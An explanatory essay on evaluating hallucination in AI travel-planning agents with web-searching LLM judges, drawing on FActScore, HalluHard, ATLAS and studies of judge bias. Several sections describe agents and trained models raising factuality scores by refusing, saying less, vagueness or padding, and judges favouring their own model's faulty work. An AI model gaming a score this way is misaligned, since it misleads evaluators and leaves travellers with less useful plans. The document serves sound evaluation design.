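Failing items the judge can't settle is the better default, because the traveller can't confirm the booking either. The appendix wording supports this, since a judge that finds no trace of a detail hasn't verified it. If these items passed, the score would miss many of the invented details it is supposed to catch. However, failing them lowers scores for trips to small towns, and a team that tunes its agent to the score may steer travellers toward chain hotels.

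In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), annotators checked model-written biographies against a fixed source, Wikipedia, and marked each fact as supported or not. The researchers then re-examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a search-based system. They attributed seven to contradictions visible only from a whole page, often because the page omitted something it would have mentioned if true. Another three were annotators' mistakes, typically over details too minor for the person's own page. Omission was usually good evidence of an error, but not always, and it is probably weaker evidence for travel plans because the web covers guesthouses less thoroughly than Wikipedia covers well-known people.

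### Requests that produce no plan

An agent may also run out of steps or give up. If only delivered plans count, an agent can improve its score by abandoning difficult requests. But an agent that returns nothing has made no false claims. Sometimes it is right to return no plan. Of the 800 tasks that Qi and colleagues wrote, 267 have no solution, and the correct response is to refuse and give the reason.

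The choice of denominator can considerably change a comparison. Min and colleagues count only the prompts that a model answers, which gives ChatGPT 58.3 percent and the older InstructGPT 42.5 percent. But ChatGPT declined 14.2 percent of the prompts, while InstructGPT declined only 0.5 percent. If refusals score zero, the figures become 50.0 and 42.3 percent, and ChatGPT's lead shrinks by about half.

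Suppose a travel agent receives 100 requests and returns 90 plans. The judge confirms every item in 63 of the plans and refutes at least one item in each of 15 others. In the remaining 12, it refutes nothing but leaves at least one item unsettled.

| | Share of 100 requests | Share of 90 delivered plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unsettled items fail | 63% | 70% |
| Unsettled items pass | 75% | 83% |

All four figures describe the same agent on the same day. The left-hand column corresponds to "plans attempted" in the appendix and is the better headline figure if the evaluator scores impossible requests separately.

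### Whole plans or single items

Min and colleagues designed their measure as an alternative to all-or-nothing scoring, which they argued gives zero both to a text that is two-thirds right and to one that is nine-tenths wrong. They split each biography a model writes into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each, and calculate the share that the source supports. The model's score is the average share across its biographies.

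*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the measure, restates its three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Wikipedia biographies come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but travel plans checked on the web do not, because booking sites contradict one another and a false claim about a flight does far more damage than one about lunch. The all-or-nothing score also ignores importance, since a single false claim about lunch fails the whole plan. A second all-or-nothing rate that covers only transport and lodging would help.

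One advantage of all-or-nothing scoring is that the result doesn't depend on how finely the evaluator divides a plan. For example, a plan with 14 items, including two flights, fails if one arrival time is wrong, whether the evaluator counts each flight as one item or four (airline, route, departure and arrival). But splitting the flights this way raises the share of true items from 93 to 95 percent.

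### Longer trips, lower scores

A longer plan has more chances to include a false item. ATLAS's three-day sandbox plan for Myrtle Beach has 14 items, and its first seven-day plan for California has 32, counting a hotel once for each night. If each item is true with probability p, independently of the others, then all n items in a plan are true with probability pⁿ.

| Share of items that are true | Clean 3-day plans (14 items) | Clean 7-day plans (32 items) |
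|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 19% |
| 98% | 75% | 52% |
| 99% | 87% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

If an agent is right about 99 percent of items, more than a quarter of its week-long plans would contain at least one error. For 90 percent of those plans to have no errors, the agent could get only about one item in 300 wrong. The mix of trip lengths also affects the overall score, so results from a set of weekend trips and a set of longer ones are not comparable. TravelPlanner's validation set has 60 requests for each of its three trip lengths, which makes it easy to publish a separate rate for each.

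Independence between errors is a poor assumption, though, because one failure can cause several errors. If the restaurant search for San Diego fails, the planner may invent every meal there. If the search agent looks up the wrong Washington, everything it finds there is wrong for the trip. A single invented hotel may also fill three nights.

Scores also depend on the request. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's biographies scored 80 percent for the most familiar people and 16 percent for the rarest. PerplexityAI also scored much lower for rare people, even though it could search. All the systems they studied made more errors later in the text, which the researchers attribute partly to earlier errors leading to new ones. Travel plans could similarly contain more errors for small towns and for the last days of a long trip.

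For the same share of true items, more plans are clean when errors cluster. If 100 week-long plans contain 3,200 items and 32 of those are false, 68 plans are clean when each false item is in a different plan, and about 72 are clean when the errors are independent. If the errors come in groups of four, such as all the meals in one city, they affect at most eight plans, so at least 92 are clean. If all 32 errors are in one plan, the other 99 are clean.

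The sandbox results for ATLAS show this kind of clustering, though for constraints rather than items. Each plan has eight commonsense constraints, and with Gemini-2.5-Pro, ATLAS passed 88.5 percent of them overall. If failures had been independent, at most 38 percent of plans would have passed all eight, but Choi and colleagues report that 48.3 percent did.

An evaluator therefore can't calculate the plan-level rate from the item-level rate, or the reverse, and has to measure both. Because hallucinations cluster within plans, 3,200 items from 100 plans also provide less information than 3,200 independent items. Evaluators should calculate error bars with the plan as the unit, for example by resampling whole plans.

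### Raising the score by saying less

Taken literally, the formula gives a perfect score to a delivered plan with no items, because nothing in it is false. An agent can also raise its score less obviously by including fewer items. If it cuts the week in California from 32 items to 20 by dropping some meals and sights, and 99 percent of its items are still true, the expected share of clean plans rises from 72 to 82 percent. Vagueness can also raise the score, since "HA" is much harder to get wrong than a full flight number.

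Training experiments provide evidence that models learn to do this. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with a reward of 1 if an answer had no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 otherwise. This reward is the no-hallucination rate applied to single answers. They also scored how well each answer covered a checklist of points the question called for.

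| | Fully supported answers | Factual sentences per answer | Checklist coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 21.4% | 16.0 | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 41.2% | 11.7 | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B before training | 20.6% | 19.4 | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B after training | 51.2% | 8.6 | 16.3% |

Both models roughly doubled their scores or more than doubled them, and both covered less of what the user needed. The arithmetic for trip length gives an estimate of how much brevity contributed, though only a rough one because the figures are averages over four quite different benchmarks. If each sentence had the same independent chance of being supported before and after training, writing fewer sentences would alone have raised Qwen's score to about 32 percent and DeepSeek's to about 50 percent, accounting for over half of Qwen's gain and nearly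 all of DeepSeek's.

Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect, raising Qwen's coverage to 54.6 percent but leaving only 9.7 percent of its answers fully supported. Rewarding a weighted mix of support, coverage and relevance improved both figures over the untrained model, though support rose only to 27.3 percent. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that models learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers.

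ATLAS was not trained on its score, but developers who choose prompts or models by the no-hallucination rate could unintentionally produce the same effect as training on it.

Scoring a plan by its share of true items encourages padding. If 30 of a plan's 32 items are true, the share is 94 percent, and adding ten famous landmarks would raise it to 95 percent without correcting either false item. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for detail raised the share of true statements partly because the model added less relevant general facts. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 36.9 percent of the time. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found supported but irrelevant filler in about two-fifths of the long responses from every method that answers at length.

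Padding a plan doesn't raise the all-or-nothing rate, and cutting items at random doesn't raise the expected share of true ones, so publishing both scores makes either trick easier to spot. A completeness check is still necessary. TravelPlanner's check fails a plan that omits key information, such as a night's accommodation, but it can pass a plan with one sight a day as well as a plan with two. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the share of refusals and the average number of facts per response alongside their score. For travel plans, the equivalents are the delivery rate and the number of items per plan.

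### What to report

| Figure | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Delivery rate, with impossible requests scored separately | Whether the agent avoids errors by returning nothing |
| No-hallucination rate over all attempted plans, once with unsettled items failing and once with them passing | How far the result depends on items that nobody could settle |
| Share of true items | Whether failed plans contain one error or many |
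| Share of attempted plans with all transport and lodging true | How often the costliest errors occur |
| Share of complete plans, and average number of items per plan | Whether the agent improves its score by saying less |
| Share of attempted plans that are clean and also meet every constraint | How often the traveller gets a plan that is both true and suitable |

Evaluators should report each figure by trip length, list the fields they checked, and state whether those fields include the prices used to calculate the budget. They should also count separately the plans that are free of hallucination and meet every constraint. If 90 percent of plans are free of hallucination and 80 percent meet every constraint, the share that do both could be anywhere from 70 to 80 percent.

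## Running a judge that has its own search tool

Choi and colleagues built their judge on the same base model as the agents but did not publish its prompt, its queries or the pages it found. Anyone repeating the measurement has to design these or borrow them.

The fullest published procedure to borrow from is in *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026), although the paper isn't about travel. *HALLUHARD* measured how often chat models make claims that their cited sources don't support.

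### How HalluHard checks an answer

The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so every conversation has three turns. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims, which gives the judge a starting point for its search.

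Outside programming, the judge works claim by claim. A language model first extracts the claims that have a citation. For each claim, the judge writes a search query, receives five results, and picks up to two web pages and one PDF to open in full. If the evidence is insufficient, it rewrites the query and tries again, for up to five rounds. Software then cuts the collected text into blocks and keeps the roughly 1,500 words most relevant to the claim. GPT-5-mini uses these to decide whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. If GPT-5-mini can't decide, the claim goes to a model that searches the web on its own.

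One example in the paper is a claim that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited SimpleQA paper is real, but the claim fails because the questions are meant to have answers that don't change over time.

Programming answers need a different method. They seldom cite anything, and a function that looks invented may be defined a few lines earlier in the answer. A judge that searched the web for that function alone would find nothing and wrongly report a hallucination. Fan and colleagues therefore give GPT-5-mini the whole answer and web search, and have it look for faulty installation commands, imports and function calls. They count the whole answer as hallucinated if it contains one such error. To save time, they also tell the model to stop checking a category once it finds an error there.

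A judge can look up a restaurant from a travel plan without seeing the rest of the plan, but it needs the route and date to check an entry like "HA, 15:19". Reading the whole plan at once supplies that context and takes fewer calls to the judge. However, a judge that stops at the first error can't report the share of items that are true. Checking item by item gives both that share and a verdict on the whole plan, as long as the judge sees each item with its context.

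To test the claim-by-claim judge, two postgraduate students extracted and checked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took around ten hours. Fan and colleagues also ran two other automatic judges on the same claims: an OpenAI model with web search, and SAFE, an older system that reads only the snippets on a search results page.

| Agreement | Cited source exists as described | Source supports the claim |
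|---|---|---|
| Between the two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The last three rows use the students' consensus, so they aren't directly comparable with the first. Many disagreements were about strictness. For instance, the judge rejected one citation because it gave an article's pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645, while a student accepted it. In another test on 100 legal claims, a human annotator agreed with the judge 94 percent of the time about whether the source existed and 86 percent of the time about whether it supported the claim.

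Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average hallucination rate among the systems with web search, at 30.2 percent, compared with 60.0 percent without search. GPT-5.2 Thinking had a rate of 38.2 percent with search and 53.8 percent without. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes the best result as incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases. That is a little loose, because the 30.2 percent averages three rates for single claims and one for whole programming answers, and a true claim can count as hallucinated if its citation is wrong.

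Search didn't always lower error rates. With search, Opus's error rate in programming rose from 25.7 to 29.0 percent, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's error rate in law rose from 33.5 to 35.6 percent.

| Research questions | Source missing or miscited | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
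| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, both models nearly always cited real sources, but about half of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims still went beyond what the source supported. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. Travel-planning agents may have similar trouble with prices on booking sites.

In law, research and medicine, the models also hallucinated more in later turns. In research conversations, 3 to 20 percent of the incorrect references from the first turn came up again later, depending on the model. A travel evaluation with several rounds of feedback should therefore judge the plan from every round, including items that haven't changed.

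These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The text of HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* still names Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with search as the strongest configurations. It gives a hallucination rate of about 30 percent for both, which understates GPT-5.2's rate. The procedure is less dated than the percentages. C4DT's *HalluHard*, a project page, lists scripts for generating answers, judging them in either mode and producing reports. An evaluator would have to rewrite the prompts for travel.

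### Requests, dates and logs

A live evaluation starts with a fixed set of requests and travel dates. Choi and colleagues reused an existing set of 180 requests, which is quicker than writing new ones, but new requests make sense for an agent that will plan other kinds of trips. In a comparison, every agent should get the same request, with the same dates, on the same day. Running one agent on the whole set before starting the next is easier, but a fare sale might then benefit only one of them. A badly chosen date, such as one for which an airline hasn't published its schedule yet, will leave every agent with empty search results.

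While the agent plans, ordinary software should save each query, the time, and the full results before any model rewrites them. Text takes up little space, and saving only the links takes even less but is risky. Fan and colleagues had to leave out Gemini's search mode because their judge couldn't open the links it returned. Repeating the agent's searches later is no substitute, since the results may have changed.

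A gap in the log is easy to mistake for a hallucination. If no logged search accounts for a hotel in the plan, the model may have made up the hotel, or the software may have failed to save the search. A quick way to check for missing searches is to compare the number in the log with the number on the search provider's bill.

### From plan to queries

ATLAS's plans are easy to split into items because each day has labelled fields. A script can treat each filled field as an item and split lists of attractions at the semicolons. A language model has to extract the items from a plan written in prose, which costs more, and the model could miss some. In Fan and colleagues' test, however, the extractor did better than the students. It found all 120 claims that both students had found and seven valid claims that at least one student had missed, and it wrongly included only one.

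Each item should make sense without the rest of the plan. "Humble Bird, Los Angeles" in the breakfast field for day two becomes "A restaurant called Humble Bird in Los Angeles serves breakfast on Monday 8 September 2025". The script can fill in the meal and date. Without them, the judge will pass restaurants that are real but closed at that time.

Merging duplicates saves some searches. ATLAS's first plan for a week in California has 32 items but only 28 different places and journeys to look up, because each of its three hotels covers two nights and the restaurant Sweet Maple appears twice. The two visits to Sweet Maple still need separate verdicts, because one is for dinner and the other for breakfast. Merging duplicates across all the agents' plans also helps in a comparison, because two agents that chose the same hotel for the same dates then get the same verdict on it.

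The next step is to write a neutral search query for each item, one that doesn't contain the answer the plan needs. For example, "Griffith Observatory opening hours" is better than "Griffith Observatory open Monday", which favours pages containing those words. For a flight, the query should cover every flight on that route and date, and the judge can then look for the one in the plan. Neutral queries are harder to write for hotels and restaurants because the query has to include the name.

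A script can fill in fixed templates for these queries, which costs almost nothing and treats every agent alike, but it won't try other spellings. HalluHard's judge writes and revises its own queries. This finds more, but a judge that keeps searching may eventually accept something that merely resembles the item. A sensible compromise is to start with the template and let the judge revise the query only if the first search is inconclusive.

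Saving every query makes it possible to check later whether the judge changed the question to suit the evidence. It probably did if a search for "Modern Homestay 2" ends with a page about a "Modern Hostel". HalluHard's prompt for legal claims forbids this by telling the judge not to "fix" a citation. A travel prompt needs a similar rule for names, but it should allow a missing accent or a shortened title that would still lead the traveller to the right place.

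### Opening pages and giving a verdict

The cheapest judge reads only search snippets, as SAFE does. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, SAFE rejected a correct claim about particle physics because the snippets left out a detail that HalluHard's judge found in the article. Missing context like this explained half of the cases in which SAFE was wrong about a source's content and HalluHard's judge was right. For travel, a snippet may confirm a restaurant's name and city but leave out the opening hours, which are often further down the page.

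Opening pages can be inexpensive. For ten answers with about 120 claims, HalluHard's searches cost around $0.11. The judge as a whole cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model and took roughly as long. If five-day travel plans fall midway between the 14 items in ATLAS's three-day plan and the 32 in its week-long California plan, the 180 requests would produce about 4,100 items. Searches for these would cost about $4 at HalluHard's rate, plus the judge model's fees. People would need around 345 hours to check them at the students' speed of about five minutes per claim, although looking up a hotel should be quicker than reading an academic paper.

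Booking sites complicate this estimate. Some require dates before they give a price, and some block automated visitors. A judge that controls a real browser can enter the dates, but it is slower and costs more. The alternative is to leave date-dependent fields, such as price, out of the score. If most of the items the judge can't find are supposed to be listed on one site, that site is probably blocking the judge. Having the judge search the site for a large, well-known hotel is an easy way to check.

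The judge should give one of three verdicts, and the software needs a fourth label for technical failures.

| Label | When to use it | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A page confirms the whole item, including place and time | The item passes |
| Contradicted | A page gives incompatible information, such as another departure time | The item fails |
| Not found | The searches worked, but no page settles the item | The item fails in the main score and passes in the alternative one |
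| Not checked | A site blocked the judge or a tool failed | The evaluator tries again, then publishes the number left over |

HalluHard uses a yes-or-no verdict, which is easier to score but groups false claims with claims that nobody could confirm. Under its legal prompt, the judge must also answer "No" to whether there is a hallucination if it can't open the necessary pages, and record the technical problem. This avoids blaming a model for a broken website. In a travel evaluation, though, a judge following this rule would answer "No" for an invented flat whenever Airbnb blocked its access.

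The judge should have to give the page address and quote the deciding passage for every "supported" or "contradicted" verdict. This adds only a few words to each verdict, and a script can then check that the passage appears on the saved page. If it doesn't, that suggests the judge invented the passage or answered from memory. Reviewers can also read the quoted passage instead of repeating the search.

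Letting a judge answer from memory is especially risky when the question is about a small business. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and research papers and others about invented ones. The models often declined to answer questions about the invented works but were more likely to guess about the obscure real ones. A judge that hasn't retrieved a page might likewise guess about a small guesthouse.

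### Two checks on every item

Each item needs a check against the agent's own log and another against the web. The log check measures faithfulness. A script looks for one record that matches the whole item, then for the search results behind that record. This check needs no new searches, and it needs a language model only for unclear matches, such as a slightly different spelling. The judge uses its search tool for the web check, which measures factual accuracy.

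HalluHard's scores show why the log check isn't enough. Its judge tests whether a claim agrees with the cited source, not whether the source is right, and Fan and colleagues treat outdated information as a separate problem from hallucination. By that standard, an agent that accurately copies an outdated listing has made no error. The web check should catch the outdated listing, but it can't detect when an agent reached a correct answer by guessing.

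The log check is cheaper than the judge, so it makes sense to run it first. Items that fail it should still go to the judge, because the log check can't show whether the agent invented a hotel or remembered a real one. The judge shouldn't see the log check's result, since a note that the hotel is missing from the records could influence its verdict.

The judge also shouldn't rely on the page that the agent used, since reading it again mostly repeats the log check. If the agent found a restaurant on Tripadvisor, the restaurant's own website is better evidence. When there is no second source, as with a flat listed only on Airbnb, the judge can accept the original page but should note that it is the only source, so that the evaluator can count how many items depend on a single source.

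The main text of the ATLAS paper defines a passing plan as one in which every item passes both checks. The separate results still help diagnose failures. If many plans fail only the log check, the agent is relying on its memory. If many fail only the web check, the agent's sources are poor or the web has changed since it searched.

### Judging before the web changes

Choi and colleagues' live experiment lasted two weeks, and they don't specify how soon after each plan the judge started. If an evaluator starts the judge only after such an experiment ends, the judge may count up to two weeks of changes to flights and rooms as the agent's errors.

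It is better to start the judge as soon as a plan is ready, and to have it check fares and free rooms first because they can change within minutes. Flight times come next, then opening hours. Checking that a museum exists can wait a few days. Running the judge alongside the agents puts more load on the search service, which may slow down both the judge and the agents, but it doesn't require more searches in total.

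Even a judge that runs soon after the agent will sometimes find a different price. Suppose the agent's log lists a room at $180 at 10:02 and the judge finds it at $210 at 14:00. If the judge saw only the second price, it would report a contradiction. The saved page from 10:02 shows that the agent copied the price correctly and the site changed it later, so the item should pass if the score measures accuracy at the time of planning.

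The software should therefore save every page the judge opens, with the address, the time and any dates entered into the search form. Saving the text is enough for most purposes. A screenshot takes more space but preserves details that text can lose, such as a crossed-out price. Evaluators can also run a better judge on the same saved pages later, which separates mistakes in reading the pages from mistakes in finding them. Some websites restrict copying, so evaluators may have to keep the full pages private and publish only the passages that decided the judge's verdicts.

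An evaluator can test whether delay affects the score by comparing items the judge checked within an hour with similar items it checked days later. If the later group has many more contradictions, some of them probably come from changes to the web. Judging a sample of items twice, a day apart, gives a more direct estimate but requires extra searches.

### The Kona plan, item by item

ATLAS's first plan for a solo traveller from Kona, Hawaii, runs from Sunday 7 to Saturday 13 September 2025 and covers Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego. The six lookups below cover eight of the plan's 32 items, because two of the lookups are for lodgings with two nights each. The last two columns describe what a page from August 2025 would have to show.

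| Item | Neutral query | Supported by | Contradicted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Homestay 2, Los Angeles, 7–9 September | "Modern Homestay 2" Los Angeles | A lodging of that name in Los Angeles | A page that places the same lodging in another city |
| Breakfast at Humble Bird, Los Angeles, Monday 8 September | "Humble Bird" Los Angeles opening hours | Breakfast hours on Mondays | Later opening, a Monday closure or a notice that it has shut |
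| "HA" flight from Kona to Los Angeles, 7 September, 15:19 to 23:51 | Flights from Kona to Los Angeles, 7 September 2025 | A Hawaiian Airlines flight at those times | A complete schedule for the day without that flight |
| Griffith Observatory, Los Angeles, Monday 8 September | Griffith Observatory opening hours | Opening hours for that Monday | A Monday closure |
| Breakfast at Flour + Water, San Francisco, Thursday 11 September | "Flour + Water" San Francisco opening hours | Breakfast hours on Thursdays | Hours that begin after breakfast |
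| "Quaint And Cozy One Bedroom Unit With Patio", San Diego, 11–13 September | "Quaint And Cozy One Bedroom Unit With Patio" San Diego | A San Diego listing with that title | A page that places the same listing in another city |

The appendix to the ATLAS paper contains the plan but no web page for any of these six items. On that evidence, the web verdict for each is "not found", and nobody can run the faithfulness check without the agent's log.

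Choi and colleagues' feedback to the system calls Modern Homestay 2 hallucinated. This was presumably the result of a check, but they give no source or passage, so a reader can't tell whether the judge found contrary evidence or found nothing. It probably found nothing, because no website lists hotels that don't exist. A judge will therefore usually mark an invented hotel as "not found" rather than "contradicted".

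The San Diego flat would also be hard to check, because its title, "Quaint And Cozy One Bedroom Unit With Patio", sounds more like an advertisement than a name, and the host can change it at any time. A search for the title might find nothing even if the flat was available that week. If the agent's log had included the listing's URL, the judge could have opened it directly.

Choi and colleagues give no source for their objection to Humble Bird either. The judge would have to check whether the restaurant exists and serves breakfast on Mondays. The feedback doesn't mention Flour + Water, but the breakfast there needs the same check.

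In September, Los Angeles is three hours ahead of Hawaii, so a flight that leaves Hawaii at 15:19 and reaches Los Angeles at 23:51 takes 5 hours and 32 minutes. The return flight from San Diego, from 11:17 to 14:19, would take 6 hours and 2 minutes. Both durations are plausible, and a script could use this calculation to reject impossible times. But a model can also generate plausible times for a flight that doesn't exist, so only a schedule can confirm the flight. The judge would also need a rule for flights that Hawaiian Airlines sells but a partner operates. Accepting them seems fair, since the traveller would find the flight under Hawaiian's flight code.

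Any one of these six verdicts is enough to give the plan a score of 0 if unsettled items count as failures. If they count as passes, all six pass, and the result depends on the other 22 lookups.

Checks made now cannot settle what was true in August 2025. Humble Bird may have opened or closed since then, so whether it has a website today doesn't show whether it existed at the time. The observatory's current hours may not have applied that September. Old flight records could show whether a Hawaiian Airlines plane left Kona at 15:19 on 7 September, but not whether the airline was offering that flight when ATLAS wrote the plan. A web archive might have a restaurant's opening hours from the right month, but it is much less likely to have the search results for one person looking for a room in Los Angeles on two particular nights.

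## Testing whether the judge is right

One wrong verdict can change a plan's score, so a judge needs testing before anyone relies on its figures. Choi and colleagues don't report how often their judge is right. They call it "independent" in the main text of the ATLAS paper, although it shares the agents' base model.

A judge can be independent of an agent in three ways, and each removes different shared errors.

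| Kind of independence | Shared errors it removes | Shared errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| A separate run | The judge repeats the agent's reasoning because it has just read it | Whatever the model misremembers or finds plausible |
| A different model | False memories and habits peculiar to one model | Mistakes that most models make, and false web pages |
| A different search service and different sources | Gaps in one search index, and reliance on the same outdated page | Falsehoods that many sites repeat |

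ATLAS's judge ran separately from the agents but used the same model. It is unclear whether the judge used different sources. The agents searched with Google, and if the judge's "own search tool" was also Google, it would have returned much the same pages.

The evidence for hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge is mixed. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) cites earlier work in which agents' confident closing messages misled judges. But in Li's own experiment with coding agents, randomly showing or hiding that message had no detectable effect on how often the judges accepted failed work. Hiding the message is still a sensible precaution because it has no downside.

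### When the judge and the agent share a model

A judge shows *self-preference* if it favours its own output more than the output deserves. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this with yes-or-no verdicts, the kind a travel judge gives. Twelve models judged their own answers and one another's. Some tasks were programming problems, for which running the code shows whether an answer is right. Self-preference was measured as the rate at which a judge marked its own failures as passes, divided by the rate at which it did so for unrelated models' failures. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

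| Judge | Correct verdicts on programming | Self-preference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own faulty code as faulty code from an unrelated model. A model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code may misunderstand it again when it judges the code, so GPT-5 may have favoured its own code without recognising its style. The score is inflated either way.

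The effect was much weaker for simple instructions, such as avoiding commas. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. Pombal and colleagues also found slightly more self-preference when judges considered one requirement at a time instead of all of them together, which is a slight reason not to judge travel plans item by item. Giving the judges more time to reason didn't reduce self-preference.

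A judge may also rate its own model's work highly because the work is good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by comparing the judge's scores with reference scores for the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how different judges treated the same answers. Across four families of open-weight models, each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges. A simpler measure that ignored the quality of the answers would have put the bias at 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi, but the corrected figure was 7.6 points for both.

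Familiar wording seems to explain much of this effect. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge, the effect shrank by 61 percent, though they don't claim to have shown a cause. Their models are old, and the judges chose the better of two answers rather than checking facts.

A travel judge sees little of the agent's style once a script has turned the plan into separate statements. The names still come from the agent, though, and a hotel name that is probable in one run of a model will also be probable in another. Making the judge quote a page should reduce self-preference. None of these experiments gave the judges a search tool, so they can't show how much self-preference remains in a judge that has one.

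An evaluator can measure self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor output from its own model, by using two models from different developers, each as both an agent and a judge. Both judges get the same items and saved pages. If each judge passes more of the false items from its own model's agent than the other judge does, the judges show self-preference.

### What a judge from another developer adds

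Switching to a judge from another developer can leave many of the same errors in place. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

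The pattern persists in recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the researchers estimate the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as

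n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The result for these three judges is about 1.4. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds of judge from different vendors.

Correlation of this size would matter greatly for travel plans. Suppose two judges each wrongly reject 1 percent of true items, and an item passes if either judge accepts it. If their errors were independent, both would reject one true item in 10,000, and nearly all of a perfect planner's 32-item plans would pass. With a correlation of 0.56, both would reject about one true item in 180, and only 83 percent of those plans would pass. Accepting an item when only one judge approves it also lets more false items through.

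Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small open-weight ones, with a correlation of 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised majority-vote accuracy only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3 percent.

These judges weren't looking up facts, so two judges with search tools may share more or fewer errors than these did. Much will depend on what they read. If both open the same false page, the second judge won't help much.

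### True items that fail and false items that pass

A judge may reject a real place because the web has little about it, because a site blocks the judge, or because the judge searches for a different spelling of the name than the agent used. A restaurant in Japan, for example, may have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. These errors tend to cluster, since one blocked booking site can affect every plan that uses it, and spelling differences can affect every plan for a country with a non-Latin script.

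A judge may also accept a false item because a web page repeats it. Weldborough, a village in north-east Tasmania, has no hot springs. In July 2025, the tour company Tasmania Tours published an article on its website recommending "Weldborough Hot Springs" as one of seven hot-spring experiences for 2026. *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) reports that the company's owner had outsourced its marketing to a firm that used AI. He said he normally reviewed posts but that some had gone online by mistake while he was abroad.

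The owner of a nearby pub told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that a group of 24 drivers from the mainland had made a detour to find the springs. The company has since deleted the article. In RNZ's (2026) coverage of the case, the tourism researcher Anne Hardy warned that such errors could be extremely dangerous on Tasmania's remote walks, which have no phone coverage.

An AI judge could have failed here, although none was involved. In late 2025, a search for the springs would probably have found the article, which gave a name and location, appeared on a real tour company's website, and also listed the real Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs. A judge that needed one page to confirm the item would have passed it. A different model would probably have read the article the same way, and a different search engine could easily have found it too.

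Asking for a second page would have helped only if that page drew on a different source, because travel sites copy one another. Phoning the pub would have settled the matter, but a judge usually can't make phone calls. It could instead treat a natural attraction as unconfirmed until it finds the place on an official map or in a parks directory.

The same search in 2026 finds news reports that the springs don't exist. Almost any judge should now reject the springs, even one that would have accepted them a few months earlier. Well-known hallucinations therefore make poor test items.

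### From wrong verdicts to wrong scores

A judge's errors add up over a long plan just as an agent's do. If a judge wrongly rejects 1 percent of true items, independently of one another, only about 72 percent of a perfect planner's 32-item plans will pass. For 95 percent of those plans to pass, the judge can wrongly reject only about one true item in 600.

A plan with false items passes only if the judge misses all of them. Suppose a judge misses 30 percent of false items and makes no other mistakes. It will pass 30 percent of plans with one false item, 9 percent of those with two, and fewer than 3 percent of those with three. It will therefore pass more of the flawed plans from agents that tend to make only one mistake per plan.

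Overall agreement with people can hide both problems. The invented figures below are for a judge that checks 1,000 items, 970 of which are true.

| Judge's verdict | Item is true | Item is false |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 955 | 12 |
| Contradicted | 3 | 8 |
| Not found | 12 | 10 |

If only "supported" counts as a pass, this judge classifies 973 of the 1,000 items correctly, just three more than a judge that passed everything. It passes 12 of the 30 false items and rejects about 1.5 percent of the true ones. Those wrongful rejections would lower a perfect planner's score on week-long trips to about 62 percent.

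Evaluators should therefore publish the whole table. It also shows which verdicts to trust. Here "supported" is nearly always right, but more than half of the "not found" items are real. An evaluator who saw this would have people recheck the "not found" items before failing a plan because of them.

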